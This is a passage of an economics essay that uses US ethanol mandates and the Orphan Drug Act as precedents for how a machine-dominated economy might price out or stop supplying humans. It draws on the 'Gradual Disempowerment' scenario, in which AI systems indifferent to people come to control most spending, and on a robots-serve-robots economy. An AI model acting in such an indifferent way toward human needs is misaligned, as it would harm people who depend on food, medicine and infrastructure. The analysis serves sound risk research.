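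Estimates also depend on what would have happened without the law. Carter and colleagues' 2013 draft compared actual prices with what they would have been if ethanol production had stayed at its 2005 level. In the 2017 paper's comparison case, production more than doubles by 2014 even without the law. Roberts and Tran (2012) instead estimated how much of the rise in food prices from 2005 to 2011 the mandate could explain, and put it at 11 to 30%.

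The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, has recently judged its effects to be smaller. Voegele (2025), in *EPA publishes third RFS impact report*, quotes the agency's conclusion that the law had a "modest positive effect" on how much biofuel Americans made and used. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), which sets the requirements for 2026 and 2027, assumes that each extra billion gallons of maize ethanol raises the maize price by 3%. At that rate, the 5.5 billion gallons that Lark and colleagues attribute to the 2007 expansion would have raised the price by about 17%, roughly half their estimate.

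EPA also finds that petrol with 10% ethanol would now be profitable without the mandate. This may not apply to the past because, as Carter and colleagues point out, investors might not have built so many plants in 2007 and 2008 without guaranteed sales. But if EPA is right, the law is less to blame and the market more. Ethanol would then be a better precedent for Pueyo's worry, because digital minds would presumably buy energy for profit, without being legally required to.

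### Who lost and who gained

Roberts and Schlenker estimated that a 30% price rise would cost the world's food consumers $155 billion a year. Most of that money would go to farmers and other producers. Countries that export food would gain at the expense of those that import it, which include most developing countries.

Relative to income, the loss was largest for poor people. In 2007, a year's supply of 2,000 calories a day from the four crops cost about $74 at wholesale prices, so a 30% rise adds $22. That is almost 5% of the income of someone living on $1.25 a day, but less than 0.1% for someone who earns $40,000 a year. Richer people use more grain because it feeds the animals they eat, but much of their food spending goes on processing, transport and shops. Grains supplied 57% of calories in the least-developed countries in 2007, compared with 22% in the United States.

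How a rise in grain prices affects a poor family depends on whether it sells more grain than it buys. Suppose three families each eat a tonne of maize a year, and the price rises from $150 to $195 a tonne.

| Family | Harvest | Change in yearly income or costs |
|---|---|---|
| City family | None | $45 worse off |
| Small farm | Half a tonne | $22.50 worse off |
| Larger farm | Three tonnes | $90 better off |

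The small farm loses even though it owns land, because it doesn't own enough to feed the family.

Carter and colleagues cite an estimate by Ivanic, Martin and Zaman that 44 million people fell into extreme poverty when the World Bank's food price index rose by about 30% in 2010. Ethanol was only one cause of that rise, so it can't account for all 44 million. But the estimate gives some idea of how many people a price rise of this size can push into extreme poverty.

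Drivers gained little in return. The 11 billion gallons of ethanol used 5% of the world's calories from the four crops but replaced only about 8% of American petrol by volume. The share was smaller by energy, because a gallon of ethanol holds about two-thirds as much energy as a gallon of petrol. Making the ethanol also took about 0.8 units of fossil energy for every unit of energy in the fuel.

### Bigger harvests and lower prices

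Farmers eventually grew enough maize to bring prices down. In November 2025, the US Department of Agriculture forecast that year's crop at 16.75 billion bushels, compared with about 13 billion in 2007 (DTN Progressive Farmer, *USDA Reports Summary*, 2025). Ethanol would use 5.6 billion, a third of the crop, leaving 11.2 billion for everything else. The expected average farm price was $4 a bushel (AgriNews, 2025), half the 2008 peak but, after adjusting for general inflation, about a quarter above the 2006 price.

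Higher yields were the main reason, though farmers also ploughed up new land. *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* attributes 7.8 million acres of extra cropland by 2018 to biofuels, in the version of its model that it describes as more realistic. Farmers had previously left more than half of this land uncultivated under a federal conservation scheme.

Prices could also fall because ethanol production was growing more slowly. Once nearly all American petrol contained 10% ethanol, fuel companies had trouble selling more ethanol at home. Production reached about 16.4 billion gallons in 2025, having grown much more slowly than in the years after 2005.

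Small shortfalls still move maize prices a lot. In October 2026, USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) forecast a crop of 16 billion bushels and a price of $4.70 a bushel. The crop was 4% or 5% smaller than in the previous November's forecast, and the price was 17.5% higher. DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026) reported that USDA cut its crop forecast again in November, to 15.9 billion bushels.

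Expensive oil has also renewed interest in biofuels. In June, the campaign group T&E warned that world biofuel consumption could rise by 30% in 2026 and almost 70% by 2030, in a study described in Biofuels International's *Global biofuel demand to grow by nearly 70% as food prices rise* (2026). Vegetable oil prices were already at their highest since 2022. Most of the extra fuel would probably come from food crops, since the forecasts described in Shagun's *Food crops to remain backbone of global biofuel production through 2035* (2026) show little growth in the alternatives.

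### How well the precedent fits a digital economy

Neither the share argument nor the competition argument would have helped the people who lost. Grain farming is close to perfectly competitive, with many sellers who each have to accept the market price, but the price still rose because fuel companies were bidding for the same grain. Owning almost nothing didn't protect the poorest buyers, because they were hurt by higher prices and not by anyone trying to take their money. American drivers wished them no harm and mostly didn't know they were affecting them.

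A company legally required to buy ethanol will pay almost any price for maize, while a computing firm stops bidding for a field once the rent exceeds what the field can earn. But that limit could be far above anything a poor family can pay. A government can also suspend a mandate, whereas it would need a tax or a ban to hold back millions of private buyers.

Demand from ethanol producers was also small compared with demand from a large digital economy. If machines took land that grew 20% of the world's calories, the formula above would give a price rise of nearly 120%, and it understates large changes. Nobody knows whether the elasticities would stay the same so far outside the range of ordinary harvests. An acre of solar farm produces roughly 30 times as much energy as an acre of maize grown for ethanol, so machines would need far less land for the same energy and could pay far more for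 each acre.

In the ethanol case, farmers could respond by planting pasture and idle land, but machines might compete for that land too. If farmers could not increase production at all, the supply elasticity would be zero, and diverting 5% of calories would raise prices by 5% / 0.07, or about 70%, instead of 29%.

Farmers also had time to catch up, because ethanol sales slowed when they reached a tenth of the petrol market. Digital minds have no such limit on the energy they can use. Maize takes months to grow and better varieties take years to breed, so farmers could not keep pace with the economy Hanson describes, which doubles every few weeks.

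## Medicines for rare diseases: what sellers do for a small group of buyers

When maize became expensive, anyone who could pay the new price could still buy it. In a digital economy, some necessities might not be on sale at all. Digital sellers who were indifferent to humans would supply them with food only if it was profitable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how markets "might stop producing resource-intensive human goods" and turn to more profitable work for AI systems as those systems come to control most of the spending. Human goods would first become more expensive, and some necessities might then disappear from sale. Firms might also stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. Because thinking would be cheap, people might have endless virtual worlds to explore but no food. The paper also describes a milder outcome,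 in which people stay rich in absolute terms and lose only their influence over the economy.

Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and goes further, arguing that most humans couldn't produce enough to justify the physical inputs that keep them alive. But a shop needs customers who can pay, and people with shares or land can pay without producing anything. Zvi reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that humans will own and control every AI system, and disagrees because he expects many people to let their systems run themselves. If Cowen were right, every firm's profits would go to people who need food, though perhaps to very few of them.

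Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so in its account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Medicines for rare diseases are a useful test of both views, because drug companies neglected the patients who needed them and those patients fought back.

### When a small group is worth serving

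A seller has fixed costs, which it must pay however little it sells. It will supply a good if

number of buyers × margin per buyer > fixed cost

The margin per buyer is the markup on each unit times the number of units that person buys, so it doesn't depend on the human share of the economy. If eight billion people each paid a margin of $1 a year, the $8 billion would cover the same fixed costs whether the world economy was its present size or 10,000 times larger. People with a tiny share of the world's wealth could therefore still be profitable customers, though sellers could also overcharge them.

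Sellers also wouldn't stop serving humans just because serving machines was more profitable. Software firms earn far more than bakeries, but people still open bakeries because a business is worth running if it covers its costs and pays a normal return. Better opportunities elsewhere would close a bakery only if they raised what it pays for premises, staff, supplies or loans. Digital staff should remain plentiful because they would be cheap to copy, but land and energy could become expensive.

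The meal plant from the earlier examples costs $1 million a year to keep open. Suppose it is the only one in a town of 4,000 households that each need 1,000 meals a year. A meal costs $5 to supply and a household can pay at most $10 for it, so the plant can earn a margin of up to $5,000 a year from each household.

| | Households | Largest margin per household | Most the plant can collect | Fixed cost | Stays open? |
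|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,000 | $5,000 | $20 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Growth elsewhere raises fixed costs 30-fold | 4,000 | $5,000 | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| Machines abandon a shared power line that costs $25 million a year | 4,000 | $5,000 | $20 million | $26 million | No |
| Each household's income falls by $4,900 | 4,000 | $100 | $0.4 million | $1 million | No |
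| Most households leave | 150 | $5,000 | $0.75 million | $1 million | No |

If fixed costs rose gradually, the town would have some warning. With fixed costs of $10 million a year, the plant could stay open by charging $7.50 a meal. At $20 million it would have to charge $10, and above that no price would cover its costs. Kulveit and colleagues predict the same order of events, with rising prices first and empty shelves later.

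### Too few patients to pay for the research

Drugs have large fixed costs because a company must pay for research and trials before it sells anything. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) models drug development as a series of decisions, in which a company starts each phase of trials only if expected revenue justifies the cost.

Suppose a drug's three phases of development cost $20 million, $50 million and $150 million, and its chances of passing them are 50%, 40% and 60%. A company about to start the third phase will go ahead if a successful drug would earn more than $250 million. To justify starting the second phase, the drug would have to earn about $458 million, and to justify starting the first, $625 million. A company would not start developing a drug that would earn $300 million, though it would finish one that had already reached the third phase.

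Similarly, the owner of a meal plant may keep it running as long as sales cover the yearly bills, but nobody will replace it when it wears out unless sales would also pay for a new one. Food could therefore stay on sale for years after firms stop investing in production for human customers.

In *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*, Swann writes that by the late 1970s many patients were missing out on medical progress because too few people had their disease. Swann is a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines. In the early 1980s, 20 to 25 million patients had one of about 5,000 rare diseases, some of which affected only about a dozen people. Together these patients would have been a huge market, but they needed thousands of different drugs. Biological humans in a mostly digital population would be better placed, since they all need much the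 same food.

The FDA says that fewer than 10 products for rare diseases won approval in the decade before 1983, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The National Academies' *Rare Diseases and Orphan Products* (2010) counts 34 drugs between 1967 and 1983, or about two a year. That count includes every drug that would have qualified under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, even if its maker didn't develop it for a rare disease.

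That law was the Orphan Drug Act of January 1983. It gave a company seven years of exclusive sales for an approved drug, even without a patent, and a tax credit of up to 50% of research costs, since reduced to 25%. It also provided grants for trials and advice on how to design them. A later amendment defined a rare disease as one with fewer than 200,000 American patients, or more if the company couldn't expect to recover its costs.

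The credit and the grants reduce fixed costs, while exclusive sales allow a larger margin. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop and each of 5,000 patients would bring in $30,000. The total would be $150 million, so no company would make the drug. A 50% tax credit would make it profitable, and so would a monopoly that let the company charge each patient another $15,000.

By the end of 2022, the FDA had granted 882 first approvals under the Act, about 22 a year, for 392 diseases (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023, *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*). One drug can have several such approvals, so the number of drugs is smaller. AJMC, a journal of managed care, cites a count of 599 drugs by July 2020. In 2024, 26 of the 50 new medicines approved by the FDA's drug centre were for rare diseases, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

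Fermaglich and Miller credit both the Act and scientific advances such as the sequencing of the human genome. Only about 5% of the 7,000 to 10,000 known rare diseases have an approved drug, so many patients are still waiting for one. Cancers account for 38% of the first approvals.

The Act also owed a lot to the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Patients and their families formed a coalition, and the television drama *Quincy, M.E.* ran an episode about a patient with Tourette's syndrome. Its star, Jack Klugman, whose brother was a producer on the show and had a rare cancer, then testified before Congress.

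Like the prisoners who wanted cheaper calls, the patients had relatives who could vote, but help still came slowly. The FDA had approved 49 products under the Act by 1990, seven years after it passed, and people who had lost their food supply could not wait seven years.

### From no treatment to a $4 million one

Some of these neglected patients now need the most expensive medicines in the world. Zolgensma is a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease that used to kill most severely affected children before their second birthday. It went on sale for about $2 million a dose. By early 2025 nine gene therapies cost more than that, and one of them cost $4.25 million, according to *What a $2 Million Per Dose Gene Therapy Reveals About Drug Pricing* (Fields, 2025).

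In September 2026 the company Ultragenyx set a list price of $3.95 million for Fayuvi (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). Fayuvi is the first approved treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A. Children with the disease gradually lose their mental abilities and live to about 15 on average. The company estimates that 3,000 to 5,000 people in the developed world have it, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy* (2026).

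If 4,000 people have the disease and live for 15 years on average, about 270 of them are born each year. Treating all these children at the list price would bring in about $1 billion a year. Actual sales would be lower, because doctors would miss some cases and large buyers get discounts. Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes, paid an average of nearly $1.5 million per claim for Zolgensma. But even a few hundred customers a year can be worth serving if somebody will pay enough for each one.

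These prices do more than recover the companies' own research costs. Taxpayers and charities paid for much of Zolgensma's early development, and one sick girl's parents helped raise about $2 million for the research. Ultragenyx defended Fayuvi's price by saying that lifetime care for a child with the disease can cost $8 million. That gives buyers a reason to pay, but it doesn't show what the drug cost to develop. Competition often fails to lower prices later, since only 81 of the 599 drugs in AJMC's count had a rival generic or near-copy.

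A company's indifference to a group of patients therefore doesn't protect them from high prices. The company may ignore them while they are unprofitable and then charge them as much as it can once a law makes them profitable. If a government tried to save the town's food supply by giving one plant the exclusive right to sell meals, the plant could charge $10 and take a margin of $5,000 a year from each household. The government could instead pay the plant's fixed cost directly, for only $250 per household, and then require it to sell meals at cost.

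Patients also rarely pay these prices themselves, because insurers and governments spread the cost over millions of healthy people. Where insurers and governments can't or won't pay, patients go without treatment. Fields notes that Zolgensma is out of reach for children in many poorer countries. If all humans became a neglected group, no larger human population could share the cost, so humans would have to pay it themselves or persuade digital taxpayers to help.

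### How closely new drugs follow the money

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) studies how strongly sellers respond to the size of a market by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which changed demand for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical research. The history of one law can't show the strength of that response, and neither can a simple comparison of large and small markets, because a good new drug creates its own market.

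They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to find what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and calculated how shifts in the size and income of each age group changed each category's potential market between 1970 and 2000. Then they checked whether a category gained more new drugs when its potential market grew.

A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. New drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual spending, which also seems to have grown by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market. This would explain why the response looks too strong.

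The number of drugs with new ingredients depended on both the market's current size and its expected size five years later. Firms might likewise stop developing products for humans before human spending falls, if they expect it to fall. The study left out orphan drugs, so it is a weaker guide to very small markets.

Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model does cover them. In simplified form, it is

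new drugs per year = a × Y − r, or zero if that is negative

Y is the total income of the people who need a type of drug, and r is the interest rate. The number a combines the productivity of research, the markup and the share of income that people spend on the drug. If a × Y is 0.15 and r is 0.05, a new drug arrives every ten years on average. If the patients' total income then halves, the average wait rises to 40 years, and if it instead falls by two-thirds, research stops.

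Rapid growth could also stop research, because the interest rate, r, would probably rise. At a rate of 100% a year, research would take place only if a × Y were above 1. AI researchers could offset this if they made discoveries much cheaper, which would raise a.

A high interest rate also makes buildings more expensive to finance. A $10 million meal plant costs $500,000 a year in interest at 5% and $10 million a year at 100%. People with investments might earn the higher return and could then pay more for food. A town living on a fixed basic income could not pay more, so perhaps nobody would build it a new plant, even if land and materials were as cheap as before.

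Later studies mostly find a weaker response than Acemoglu and Linn did. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used worldwide sales and found that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.3% more new drugs. On average, each additional drug required an extra $2.5 billion in revenue. They suggest that companies may be running out of easy discoveries, and that more drugs in a market mean more competition and lower margins.

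*The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a 2025 review by Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, concludes that a 10% fall in American revenue would typically reduce the number of new drugs by 2.5 to 15% in the long run. If the same relationship held for larger changes, halving revenue would reduce it by 16 to 65%. According to the review, large cuts probably do disproportionate damage. If prices fell to the cost of making the pills, companies would have no reason to develop new drugs.

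### Gardens, power grids and ports

A shrinking market for drugs mostly threatens medicines that nobody has invented yet. Food is safer in this respect, because people already know how to grow it. A vegetable garden has almost no fixed costs, and people whose labour is worth nothing to an employer can still tend one. Neglect alone shouldn't starve a family that has enough land and water, although rising rents might tempt or force it to give up the land.

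But gardens could not easily feed everyone, because most city dwellers have no land and high yields depend on fertiliser, improved seed and spare parts from large factories. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how many people an ordinary purchase depends on, from farmers and agricultural scientists to logistics workers and baristas. If one essential supplier decided that human customers were too few to be worth serving, the others might not be able to deliver.

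Power grids and ports are harder to replace on a small scale. A port needs a deep channel, a sea wall and cranes whether ten ships a year use it or a thousand. Machines could at first make such services cheaper for people by sharing the cost. If a grid costs $10 billion a year to maintain, users pay in proportion to the electricity they take, and humans take 1% of the electricity, then humans pay $100 million a year.

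If the machines then moved to their own network, humans would have to pay the whole $10 billion or close part of the grid. Computing firms might build power stations beside their computers, use voltages that would destroy household appliances, or move to deserts or into orbit. They could do this just to save money, without intending to cut people off. Critch and Tsimerman imagine an economy dominated by industries in which robots serve robots, which might have little use for facilities such as grain terminals.

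A house with solar panels and batteries can manage without the grid, but that would be much harder for a fertiliser factory. A crowded island such as Singapore has too little land to feed itself and can't replace its port with anything small. People there would do best to secure their supplies while machines still shared the port. For example, the government could charge the machines' owners a fee on every cargo and save the money to keep the grain terminal open after the machines left.
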